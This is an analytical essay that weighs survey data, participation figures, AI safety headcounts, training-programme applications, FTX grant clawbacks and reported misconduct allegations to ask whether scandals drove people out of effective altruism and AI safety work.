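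The reasons people wrote down in the supplementary survey also differed by gender. Men were more likely to mention scandals and leadership, while other respondents were more likely to mention diversity, the choice of causes and too much focus on AI. A woman who gave up on EA in 2023 might therefore have been reacting to sexism she had experienced for years and didn't regard as a "scandal".

### The people who did not answer

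All of these figures come from people who still cared enough to fill in a questionnaire about EA. This survivorship bias led to a dispute in the comments under the supplementary survey's results.

One commenter argued that the results understated the damage. Between late 2022 and late 2023, fewer people rated their satisfaction at 9 or 10 and more rated it between 3 and 5. If everyone had become less happy, there should also have been more 1s and 2s, but the number of 2s hardly changed and almost nobody gave a 1. The commenter concluded that the unhappiest people had left and were no longer answering the survey. They also estimated that satisfaction had fallen by 0.7 to 1.4 points since before the FTX collapse, which is a large drop on a scale where most people choose numbers near the top. They pointed to falling participation figures elsewhere in EA as well.

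The researchers had already acknowledged that dissatisfied people might be less likely to respond, but they thought the reverse was also plausible, because angry people may welcome the chance to complain. They found the argument about low ratings neat but too fragile, because so few people had ever chosen a 1 or a 2 that a handful of answers could create or erase the pattern. They also pointed out that people who joined EA long ago are less satisfied than newcomers. If unhappy members were steadily leaving, the remaining veterans should be unusually happy. The researchers recognised that this argument was also inconclusive, because the early members may always have been harder to please.

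The low ratings are thin evidence, but the commenter was right about the more important point, that people who have left EA are less likely to answer its survey. Someone who has stopped reading the forum won't see an announcement there, and someone who has had enough of EA has little reason to spend ten minutes on the survey. A few angry people will make a point of answering, but they are unlikely to outnumber those who have moved on.

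Comparing a community's average satisfaction before and after a scandal can be badly misleading, because the second average leaves out the people who quit. Suppose that a community has 1,000 members with an average satisfaction of 7.3. After a scandal, 80 members who had rated their satisfaction at 3 leave in disgust, and each of the other 920 becomes less satisfied by 0.4 points. The average among those who remain is still about 7.3.

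1. Before the scandal, the ratings add up to 1,000 × 7.3 = 7,300.
2. The 80 leavers take 80 × 3 = 240 points with them. The remaining 920 people have 7,060 points between them, an average of about 7.67.
3. Each of them then drops by 0.4, which brings the average to about 7.27.

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, 80 members who had rated their happiness at 3 leave, and everyone who stays becomes less happy. A survey of those who remain would show the average falling only from 7.3 to 7.27, which a sensible analyst would treat as noise. If the 80 had answered again and still given a 3, the average would have been about 6.93.

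These numbers are invented, but they are close enough to the real ones that the steady averages of 7.26, 7.16 and 7.11 are much less reassuring. The same averages would also appear if almost nobody had left or changed their mind.

The shares of people who reported drastic changes are just as sensitive to who answered. Nobody knows how likely people who had stopped working on all EA projects were to answer the supplementary survey. If they were half as likely as other people, the true share who had stopped would be about 8%, not 4.3%. If they were only a fifth as likely, it would be about 18%.

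Rethink Priorities also can't correct for this by reweighting its sample. A political pollster can compare respondents with a census and give more weight to under-represented groups. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an earlier discussion of the survey's methods, explains that EA's membership is hidden and keeps changing, that many people don't respond, and that there are few or no outside figures to check against.

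In the December 2022 survey, men were as willing to answer optional questions about FTX as about other subjects, but other respondents were less willing. Before Rethink Priorities added the FTX section, the main questionnaire asked people whether they would answer optional extra questions on other subjects, and about 82% of men and 86% of other respondents agreed. When the optional questions were about FTX, the figure for other respondents fell to 76%. Those who did answer were more worried than men about EA's norms and principles. If those who declined felt the same way, the published results slightly understate the reaction to FTX, but they may have declined because the subject didn't interest them.

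Following the same people over time is better than comparing averages. Rethink Priorities could look for about nine in ten of its 2022 respondents in the 2024 data, because they had logged in or left an email address. The share of respondents on the left had fallen, and a reader suggested that left-wing members had quit over the scandals. When Rethink Priorities checked, people on the left were no more likely to be missing from the 2024 data than people nearer the centre. Many of those who answered again had moved from "left" to "centre left".

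The researchers also reported that roughly 77% of the identifiable 2022 respondents did not appear in the 2024 survey. They can't all have left EA, since some will have missed the announcement, used a different email address or not felt like doing another survey. The figure is therefore consistent with almost any estimate of how many people left.

### No question about leaving AI safety

The surveys could not have settled whether the scandals drove people out of AI safety, even with a perfect sample, because none of the published questions covered it. Rethink Priorities asked people whether they were satisfied with EA, trusted its organisations, expected to stay in it and had stopped working on EA projects, but not whether they had ever worked on AI safety or still did.

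The survey questions about causes don't show whether people left AI safety. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of about 1,850 responses to the 2024 survey, puts AI risk among the community's top priorities, along with global health and animal welfare. But respondents were saying what they thought EA should prioritise, and someone can consider AI the most urgent problem while working in another field. Only 28.7% of respondents in 2024 described full-time work on an important cause, whether AI or any other, as their main way of doing good. The survey also asked about career strategy, with answers such as research, government and giving away part of one's earnings. Someone who moved from AI safety research to malaria research would have given the same answer before and after.

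The closest available measure of how many people left the field is the roughly 17 who had stopped working on any EA project. Nobody knows how many of them had worked on AI, or whether they stopped because of a scandal or for another reason, such as a lapsed grant or a new baby. Some may have continued AI safety work but no longer considered it an EA project.

An older forum post, *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, used a stricter definition, counting people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers high-impact. Hanna, the invented researcher who left EA's events and forum but kept testing language models, would not meet that definition. In the supplementary survey, however, she could have reported that she had stopped attending events, stopped using EA's online spaces and become less engaged. After her move to a university,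 she might also have reported that she no longer worked on any EA project.

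## Participation counts in the community and in AI safety

Unlike surveys, participation counts reflect people who cancel a newsletter or stop donating but would never fill in a questionnaire. In October 2023, a post on the EA Forum compiled public participation figures, most of them from dashboards run by CEA and by EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants. Nearly all the figures had worsened since FTX collapsed.

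### The fall after FTX

Giving pledges fell furthest, with Giving What We Can receiving about 70% fewer new pledges a month in 2023 than in 2022. CEA's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and early November 2022, and shrank in only one of those months, by four people. From December 2022 to September 2023, it lost an average of 153 subscribers a month.

December 2022 was the first month in which EA Funds had fewer donors than in the same month a year earlier, and by September 2023 it had about 20% fewer. Many people make their annual gifts in December, and in the five previous years the number of donors had risen by an average of 36% from November to December. In 2022 it rose by only 6%. The total donated is harder to interpret because a few large gifts can change it a lot. In the first nine months of 2023 it was 23% lower than in the same period of 2022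 but still 6% higher than in 2020.

The EA Forum had 143% more active logged-in users in October 2022 than a year earlier. Growth had stopped by August 2023, when the forum had almost exactly as many as in August 2022.

Some of these comparisons start from an unusually good period. William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, in the summer of 2022. The publicity brought many visitors to EA's main website, where monthly homepage views rose from 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 in October. Interest would probably have fallen in 2023 even without a scandal. Traffic to the site's introduction to EA had also begun to decline in February 2022, well before the book came out, so its record low in 2023 may partly continue an older trend. But the end of the book's publicity can't easily explain why the newsletter started to shrink after growing steadily for more than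 two years.

Conference attendance is a less useful measure of participation. EA Global, CEA's main conference series, drew more people in London in 2023 than in 2022 and fewer in the San Francisco Bay Area. But CEA chooses who can attend, both events had changed venue, and less money was available for travel.

These figures mostly describe people at the edge of the community. Subscribing to a newsletter takes a few seconds, and a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income has little to do with AI research. The count of new pledges also covers only people joining, so it can fall by 70% while every existing pledger keeps giving. The newsletter figure is new subscriptions minus cancellations, so it could have turned negative because more people unsubscribed or because fewer signed up. More cancellations would suggest disappointment, but fewer sign-ups could simply mean that CEA and student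 groups were spending less on outreach.

### 80,000 Hours, students and the public

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours seems to have avoided most of this. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, wrote in April 2023 that its metrics seemed unaffected so far, and figures the charity released later that year also showed no large effect. Todd was not a neutral observer, but the result matters more for AI safety than the newsletter does, because 80,000 Hours helps people move into that work. The charity may have been less affected because people can find its website while looking for a job, without caring about EA or even having heard of it.

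*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary of several surveys that CEA staff posted on the EA Forum in June 2023, includes interviews with university students conducted for Rethink Priorities between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 students who had come across EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Sam Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism meant or where they had first heard of it. In May 2023, CEA asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers brought up FTX, both to say that they had seen no effect.

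Rethink Priorities also surveyed the American public before and after the collapse. About 99% of the people who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to EA remained positive. The few who knew about both were about 1.5 standard deviations more negative about EA, though the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few of them. FTX may have made them more negative, or people who already disliked EA may have been more likely to remember the connection.

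Readers of the summary raised two good objections. One said that asking what EA means, or where someone first heard of it, would miss most people who had come to think less of it because of FTX. Asking directly whether they had any concerns about EA would have been a better test. Another asked about machine-learning researchers, academics at leading universities and technology workers in the Bay Area, who were more likely than the average American both to have followed the scandal and to be potential recruits. CEA had no data on these groups, but it had heard claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, which would be consistent with stigma by association.

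The surveys and the dashboards can both be right. A scandal that most students never noticed, such as Bankman-Fried's, could still reduce the number of newcomers if existing members stopped inviting students to reading groups. Rethink Priorities' supplementary survey showed that some members did stop promoting EA, at least for a while.

### Decline until 2024 and growth in 2025

Participation kept falling after the October 2023 post. *Growing requires growth*, by CEA's outgoing director of community growth, recalls that the organisation's engagement figures were still declining at the start of 2025. CEA now describes the declines of 2023 and 2024 as moderate, but in an October 2023 memo it had estimated that projects introducing people to EA had grown by 30% since 2022.

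Some of the later decline resulted from a choice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote in *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, that during 2024 it had "explicitly deprioritized trying to grow the EA community" so that it could build its own foundations first. An organisation that stops recruiting usually shrinks, so FTX can't explain all of that year's decline.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then made growth a goal, aiming for 7.5–10% in 2025. Its *CEA is growing again*, published in February 2026, reported growth of 20–25% at every level of involvement. The number of people exploring EA for the first time or in passing rose from about 47,000 to 58,000, and the number starting to make serious plans around it rose from about 3,900 to 4,900. The table shows some of the counts behind these totals, with each person counted once per row.

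| People counted by CEA | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| Attended an EA Summit (a smaller introductory event) | 409 | 1,095 |
| Attended a virtual event | 1,230 | 2,630 |
| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 |
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 |
| Read at least 20 forum posts and wrote a post or comment | 1,809 | 1,798 |

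Much of the growth came from CEA offering more. It held nine EA Summits in 2025 instead of three, launched a large online event and advertised EA Global more heavily. The forum, which relies more on people's own initiative, hardly grew. CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the extra attendance. But the number of people using CEA's programmes will rise whenever it runs more of them, so it is an imperfect measure of how many people want to be effective altruists.

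The figures also don't show whether the community has regained its 2022 size, because CEA has published these counts only for 2024 and 2025. If participation had fallen by 10% in each of the two previous years, a 25% rise would have almost exactly restored it, but after two falls of 20% it would still be a fifth below where it started. When a reader asked for earlier years on the same scale, CEA replied that its older figures were on its dashboard but organised differently.

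CEA also tries to count people who have recently taken part in its programmes and now hold jobs it considers high-impact. That number rose from about 2,250 to 2,700. It comes closer than the other figures to counting workers, but it combines all causes rather than separating out AI safety. CEA also had to estimate the figure for the end of 2025 because its data supplier had a problem in November.

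The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) gives a lower target for 2026 of 10–15% growth at each level. CEA thought EA's public image had at least stabilised, but did not claim credit for this. Its 2025 conferences produced 76% more giving pledges than those in 2024, counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. Some embarrassment about EA remained. One job candidate told CEA she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV, until a forum post satirising people who play down their connection to EA changed her mind. In the AFP interview that Khaleej Times carried, CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in October 2026.

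### Headcounts in AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated the number of people working on AI safety once before the scandals and once after. He published the first estimate, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), about six weeks before FTX went bankrupt. He listed organisations, estimated how many people at each one worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, and added independent researchers and students he could find on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Where he could, he used staff pages or asked people who worked at the organisations. Otherwise he counted the names on publications or relied on LinkedIn. His total was 363 people, of whom 277 were technical researchers and 86 worked in areas such as policy and governance.

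McAleese repeated the count three years later. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The field had apparently tripled while EA lost donors, pledgers and newsletter subscribers.

The field probably did grow, but the size of the increase is doubtful. McAleese gave a range of 140 to 761 for his 2022 total. In January 2023 the forum post *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* combined three methods of counting, one of which gave a range of 125 to 1,848 for technical workers alone. A scandal could have driven out a hundred people without moving the total outside either range.

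McAleese's list of technical organisations also grew, from about 20 in 2022 to 67 active ones in 2025. Many of the additions were new, but he acknowledged that including more organisations had raised his estimates for earlier years too. A commenter noticed that his estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from under 50 to more than 100 between the two posts. The commenter argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably still missing many of them. In a smaller error, the 2025 list included one organisation twice, with 10 workers in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate.

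The 2025 post includes a graph of the field's growth since 2010, but the line can fall only when a whole organisation closes, so it can't show whether people left organisations that stayed open after FTX. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had as many safety workers as it has now. He put Google DeepMind at 30, for example, so the graph shows 30 there in every year since the company was founded in 2010. If the team had grown to 40 and lost ten people in 2023, the graph would look the same. His data include three organisations that had closed, with about 25 workers between them, some of whom may have found other AI safety jobs.

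This method also overestimates past headcounts and therefore underestimates growth. It gives annual growth of 21% for technical work, or about 77% over three years. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates directly gives an increase of 118%, which is probably too high because the later list is more complete. The true figure may well lie between the two. The gap is much wider for non-technical work, at roughly 120% against 480%, so the non-technical part of the tripling is the least certain.

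### Applications to training programmes

Training programmes can count their applicants exactly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications for the mentoring programme's last five cohorts. The earliest of these ran in 2024.

| MATS cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 |
| 7 | 878 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 1,454 |
| 9 | 1,296 |
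| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

None of these cohorts predates FTX's collapse. The only earlier comparison is between acceptance rates, which Ryan Kidd of MATS gave in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The programme had not shrunk. MATS's report on its summer 2023 programme lists 60 participants, and the 2026 cohort had about 120. Applications must therefore have risen several times over, and a large part of that rise came after the scandals.

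An application is weak evidence that someone has entered the field, though. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports more than 18 applicants for every place in 2026, about 26% of whom had applied before. MATS also reorganised its application process that year, which may have affected how many people completed an application. Kidd reported that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing 1.25-fold. The scandals might therefore have put off hundreds of students even though every place was still filled.

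The newcomers may also be a different sort of person. One of Kidd's critics claimed that by the end of the programme, half the participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human existence. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought this "somewhat true", but said that most participants in 2025 were very concerned about the danger. Another commenter offered an innocent explanation, that people who had cared about AI safety for years had already been through the programme. If recruits now come mostly from outside EA and the rationalist community, a scandal in those communities would have little effect on how many join. It could still drive experienced people out of the field, and new graduates can't immediately replace them.

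### ChatGPT and the missing comparison

The obvious reason for the rise in applicants is ChatGPT, which came out in the same month as FTX's bankruptcy. Before then, people had to take a fairly speculative argument seriously to spend a career on the dangers of advanced AI, but now anyone could try a capable system at home. During 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, began to warn publicly about the risks, and newspapers covered the subject regularly.

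A comparison of 2022 with 2023 therefore includes the effects of both ChatGPT and the scandals. Suppose that ChatGPT brought 300 people into AI safety and the scandals kept 100 away. The field would have grown by 200, and the scandals would seem to have done no harm. The 80,000 Hours figures have the same problem, since a surge of interest in AI careers could have hidden a loss of interest in anything connected with EA.

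ChatGPT could also have made EA look worse off in these counts than it was. A student worried about AI in 2021 might have started with an EA reading group because it was the only place on campus to discuss the subject. The same student in 2024 could have joined an AI safety group directly, which would shift one participant from EA's count to AI safety's even if no scandal had influenced her.

A useful control group, like the ones in the research on retractions, would be a field that benefited just as much from the AI boom but had no links to EA. AI research in general is the closest candidate. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 post estimated that the part of the industry that makes AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than McAleese's figure for safety. OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. The simpler explanation for the difference is that companies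 had billions of dollars to spend on making better products, though scandals could conceivably have held safety back. McAleese's method also understates the growth of safety work.

### Arrivals and departures

Even perfect headcounts would not show whether scandals drove people out of the field, because the change in headcount is only the difference between arrivals and departures. A field that grows from 500 people to 600 in a year may have gained 120 and lost 20, or gained 200 and lost 100. If everyone who left was there at the start of the year, those losses are 4% and 20% of the field. A 20% loss would be alarming if it were unusual.

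By McAleese's totals, AI safety grew from 363 people in 2022 to about 1,100, which would require around 740 arrivals if nobody left. If 100 of the original 363 had quit over FTX, TIME's report or the OpenAI affair, it would require around 840. The field could therefore have tripled even if more than a quarter of the people in it in 2022 had left.

Counting departures would help, but people leave every field every year. If 50 of 500 people normally leave, and 60 leave in the year after a scandal, the extra ten may be due to chance. The number would have to rise much further to show an effect, and someone would still have to ask the people who left why they did.

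The few figures that follow individuals don't go back far enough. MATS says that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it doesn't compare those who trained before FTX collapsed with those who trained later. A researcher could look up everyone on the staff pages that McAleese used in September 2022 and record who was still in the field two years later. Doing the same with staff pages from 2019 would show how many people leave in ordinary times.

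## The loss of FTX money as a separate cause

FTX's collapse took money away from AI safety researchers regardless of what they thought of effective altruism. Some were waiting for grants that would never arrive, and others had already spent grants that the bankruptcy estate might demand back. A researcher who took a job at a software company in 2023 for either of these reasons left because of FTX, but in a headcount she would look the same as someone who left in disgust.

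### Eight months of grants

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By mid-year it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to add about $25 million soon.

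The fund found projects in three ways. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications. More than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they liked, subject to a quick check by the fund's staff. The staff also chose some projects themselves.

| How the fund found the project | All grants by mid-2022 | Grants for AI |
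|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 ($27 million) | 15 ($5 million) |
| Regrantors | 168 ($31 million) | 60 ($11 million) |
| Staff | 25 ($73 million) | 1 ($5 million) |
| Total, with rounding | 262 ($132 million) | 76 ($20 million) |

More than half of the AI money therefore came through regrantors, who mostly made small grants. Across all causes, 110 of their 168 grants were for less than $50,000, which might support one person for several months. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post by a regrant recipient, mentions that the programme funded "many independent AI safety researchers". Such researchers had no employer to keep paying them if a grant fell through.

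The $20 million leaves out whatever the fund gave to AI projects later in 2022. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the amount earmarked for AI safety at $30 million, including $1.5 million for Cornell University. Even $20 million was a lot for such a small field. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, it would pay for 200 years of work, and Stephen McAleese counted only 363 people in the whole field that September. Some of the money will have gone to things other than salaries, but losing the fund could still have pushed out a noticeable share of the field.

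FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was a $500 million investment in shares of Anthropic, an AI company that also does safety research. When FTX failed, its estate could sell the shares to other investors, and Anthropic did not have to give the money back.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that they were "devastated" about the many grants they had committed to. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and two colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They had lost both their budget and their trust in the donor that week, and either loss would have been reason enough to resign.

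### When a spent grant becomes a debt

When a US company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can try to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, including gifts, to repay creditors. These recoveries are called clawbacks. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it has already spent the money as the donor wanted. A 1998 federal law protects some charitable donations, but only those made by individuals. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that people at several organisations with FTX money said anonymously that they feared clawbacks.

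The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the legal position, and that it would set aside the full amount until it could return it. ARC's decision was one of the easier ones, because it had not yet spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to make up the difference. It acknowledged that the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent their grants and had poor prospects of raising more.

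ARC also said it might change its mind if FTX's customers unexpectedly got their money back. By May 2024 this looked likely, partly because the estate had sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). The customers would still miss most of the rise in bitcoin's price since the collapse. ARC announced in 2024 that it had returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs.

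Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, was in the position ARC had described as harder. After the estate filed a complaint for about $5 million, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said on the EA Forum that the organization had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on those two websites and on the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace that it later closed. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had covered for a property purchase, and he said Lightcone had never owned it.

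Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer. Habryka wrote that Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023, and that he would probably have returned the FTX money unprompted if he could have. ARC and Lightcone therefore seem to have behaved differently mainly because ARC still had the cash. A voluntary repayment doesn't show that a group had turned against FTX more strongly than one that didn't repay.

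Lightcone eventually settled. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the fund's parent organisation together provided $1.7 million for the settlement. Much of this was an advance on future support, and Tallinn planned to withhold half of any later grants to Lightcone until he had recovered $1.29 million. Lightcone's legal fees came to about 15% of what FTX had given it. The case took up most of Habryka's energy for a year, though he stayed in the field.

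Habryka argued that bankruptcy law treats non-profits unfairly, and mentioned judges who had ruled against non-profits while calling for changes to the law. A commenter replied that a charity at least gets some use out of a grant, whereas the people FTX defrauded got nothing from it. The commenter was also wary of a rule protecting gifts made shortly before a bankruptcy, because a failing company could then give away money it owed to creditors.

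The estate also investigated the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena the Center's records, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, which also reported that the estate accused the Center of failing to account for them voluntarily, although the two had spoken by phone and exchanged emails.

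Ignoring the estate's messages isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Habryka had ignored some too, because every lawyer he consulted advised him to wait, though he later thought the advice was probably wrong. The subpoena request came almost a year after the bankruptcy, and it sought information, not yet repayment. A non-profit that might owe $6.5 million has good reason to delay hiring, even if it never has to pay.

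The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity to which CEA belonged, paid the estate $26,786,503. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* describes this as equal to everything the charity had received from FTX in 2022. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. About $22.5 million of the payment came from Effective Ventures' American arm. Habryka drew attention to the court filing in *Habryka's quick takes*, and a reader who went through it found that most of the American money had been for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants.

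That filing also said it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of FTX money passed on by Effective Ventures. An independent researcher with a $40,000 grant was therefore probably never in much danger of being sued, though she had little way of knowing this in November 2022.

GiveWell, which works on global health, got better terms. It had directed a $1.5 million grant of FTX money to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary that supplied the grant each repay half of it, minus costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024, which protected those charities from claims. The cost of taking FTX's money depended a good deal on when a settlement came and who could afford to pay for it.

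### What other funders replaced

In November 2022, the month of the collapse, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1,250,000, exactly the amount that ARC was setting aside. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists this grant alongside another of $265,000. Open Philanthropy described the larger grant as two years of general support and did not mention FTX, so the matching sums could be a coincidence. But ARC had said that other supporters were willing to fill the gap, and the obvious explanation is that Open Philanthropy was replacing the lost grant. If so, ARC's researchers may not have noticed any interruption.

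Effective Ventures also protected its projects. Its managers said they had already secured the money for the settlements and that no project would have to contribute more. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* noted that the charity's main sources of income were individual donors and Open Philanthropy. It also quoted the charity's statement that all the money had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the original donor's support. This is consistent with Habryka's guess but doesn't confirm it. Someone from the Atlas Fellowship, for which the filing listed $2.5 million, said it would not have a budget shortfall either.

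Lightcone had much less help. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023, but Lightcone's spending still fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

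FTX was only part of the reason Lightcone lost funding. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy distributes, later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone believed this was partly to protect the reputation of Good Ventures' co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz. If a Lightcone employee had then lost her job, the immediate cause would have been a lack of money, but the underlying cause would have been closer to stigma by association.

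ARC and Effective Ventures were well-known organisations with close ties to other donors. Independent researchers on small regrants were less well known, and some had presumably been funded because a regrantor knew about work that larger funders had overlooked. They are the most likely to have stopped, paused or changed jobs, but organisations' accounts of their settlements can't show how many did, and few of the researchers are likely to have published a statement about it.

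Some FTX grantees may also have been new to the field. Suppose a programmer quit his job in April 2022 to study AI safety on an FTX regrant, then went back to programming the following spring. The field would have kept him longer if FTX had stayed solvent. But if he had come only because of the grant, his departure left the field no smaller than it would have been without FTX. Losing newcomers like him would have partly reversed the growth from an unusually generous year of funding.

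### Separating lost money from lost trust

Two hypothetical independent researchers gave up AI safety work in the spring of 2023. The first had been promised an FTX grant that never arrived. Two other funders turned her down, and she took a job in finance. The second had a year left on a grant from another donor. After FTX collapsed, he stopped trusting effective altruists' judgement, including on AI, and returned the rest of the money.

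Both researchers would have continued if FTX had been an honest business, so the scandal caused both departures. But a replacement grant would have kept the first researcher and not the second. If a community assumed she left for his reason, it might spend years reforming its leadership when it needed an emergency fund. The opposite mistake would lead it to offer money to people who didn't want it.

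An investigator could start with the Future Fund's payment records, which should show whom the fund had approved, how much it had paid them and when each grant was due to end. With those dates, the investigator could check whether people left as their money ran out. The investigator could also compare researchers who were paid in October 2022 with those who were still waiting in November. If the difference was only due to paperwork, the two groups should have been similar and equally angry about FTX, so a higher rate of departure among those who were never paid would suggest that people left because they lost funding. The comparison would be imperfect because the people who had been paid had to worry about clawbacks.

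Other funders' application files would be even more revealing. Someone who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy in December 2022 was trying to stay in the field and still willing to take EA-linked money. Someone who turned down an offer probably had a reason to leave other than lost funding. Not applying is harder to interpret, because a researcher might have been disgusted with EA or might have expected a rejection.

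A wider comparison could use researchers whose pay never came from FTX. As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers had FTX grants, 100 similar researchers had other funding, and about 10 in each group would normally leave over 18 months. After the collapse, 25 of the FTX group and 13 of the others leave over the same period. The second group lost no grants, so its three extra departures are probably due to lost trust and stigma. If these affected the FTX group equally, they explain three of its 15 extra departures, and the loss of money explains the other 12.

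That estimate could be too high or too low. FTX's grantees may have felt more betrayed than other researchers, in which case some of the 12 left because they had lost trust. But the grantees would also have applied to the remaining funders, leaving less money for everyone else, so some of the three in the other group may have left because they couldn't renew their grants.

Interviews could settle some of these cases, but asking only why someone left would not be enough. A former grantee who answers "FTX" might mean the unpaid grant, the fraud or both. It would be more useful to ask whether she would have stayed if another funder had offered her the same amount the following week.

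## First-hand reports of sexual misconduct and abuse of power

A new grant would not have kept a researcher who left because a colleague harassed her, or because nobody would hire her after she complained. Most of what is known about such departures comes from the women themselves, and much of it consists of allegations. A few cases also include an admission by the accused or by an organisation, or an investigator's finding.

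### What TIME and Bloomberg reported

The seven women who spoke to TIME described incidents mainly in the Bay Area, but also in three other US states and overseas. One said that while she was an undergraduate, a man who had held significant roles at two EA-aligned organisations asked her to join his polyamorous relationship. Another described an influential man whose role included steering promising students into coveted jobs. She said that he arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, that she then found she was expected to stay in his home, and that he made a sexual remark to her when she arrived.

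TIME checked these accounts against documents and screenshots from the time, and with other people involved and people the women had confided in soon afterwards. For example, Sonia Joseph described a dinner in 2018, when she was 22 and starting out in AI research, where a prominent man in the field argued for sexual relationships between older men and very young women. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had told her about it. Such corroboration makes it unlikely that someone invented a story years later, but it can't establish what happened when two people were alone.

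In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend of sexual misconduct. He was one of two leaders of a shared house in San Francisco where effective altruists lived alongside AI researchers and founders. The other leader, a woman, said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and she recommended that he step down. He denied both women's allegations. He told TIME that his former girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup, and that his co-leader was using the allegations to keep control of the house. The police confirmed that both women had filed reports but gave no details of any action.

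A resident suggested a mediator who was well known in the community for handling such cases. Both women had the impression that the mediator was discouraging them from going to the police and was worried about the man's career. The mediator said her words had been misrepresented and she believed the women. She added that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people. The man eventually resigned as co-leader, but nobody with the authority or training to investigate ever decided whether the allegations were true.

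Julia Wise of CEA, who had been receiving about 20 complaints a year, told TIME that it was hard to compare EA with the rest of society without a membership list or a formal complaints process. Vox's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct*, by a journalist who considers herself part of EA, argued that organisers can ban someone from a conference, but nobody can expel him from a movement with no hierarchy. A woman harassed at a house party where she also hopes to meet investors may have nobody to complain to, unlike an employee with a human resources department.

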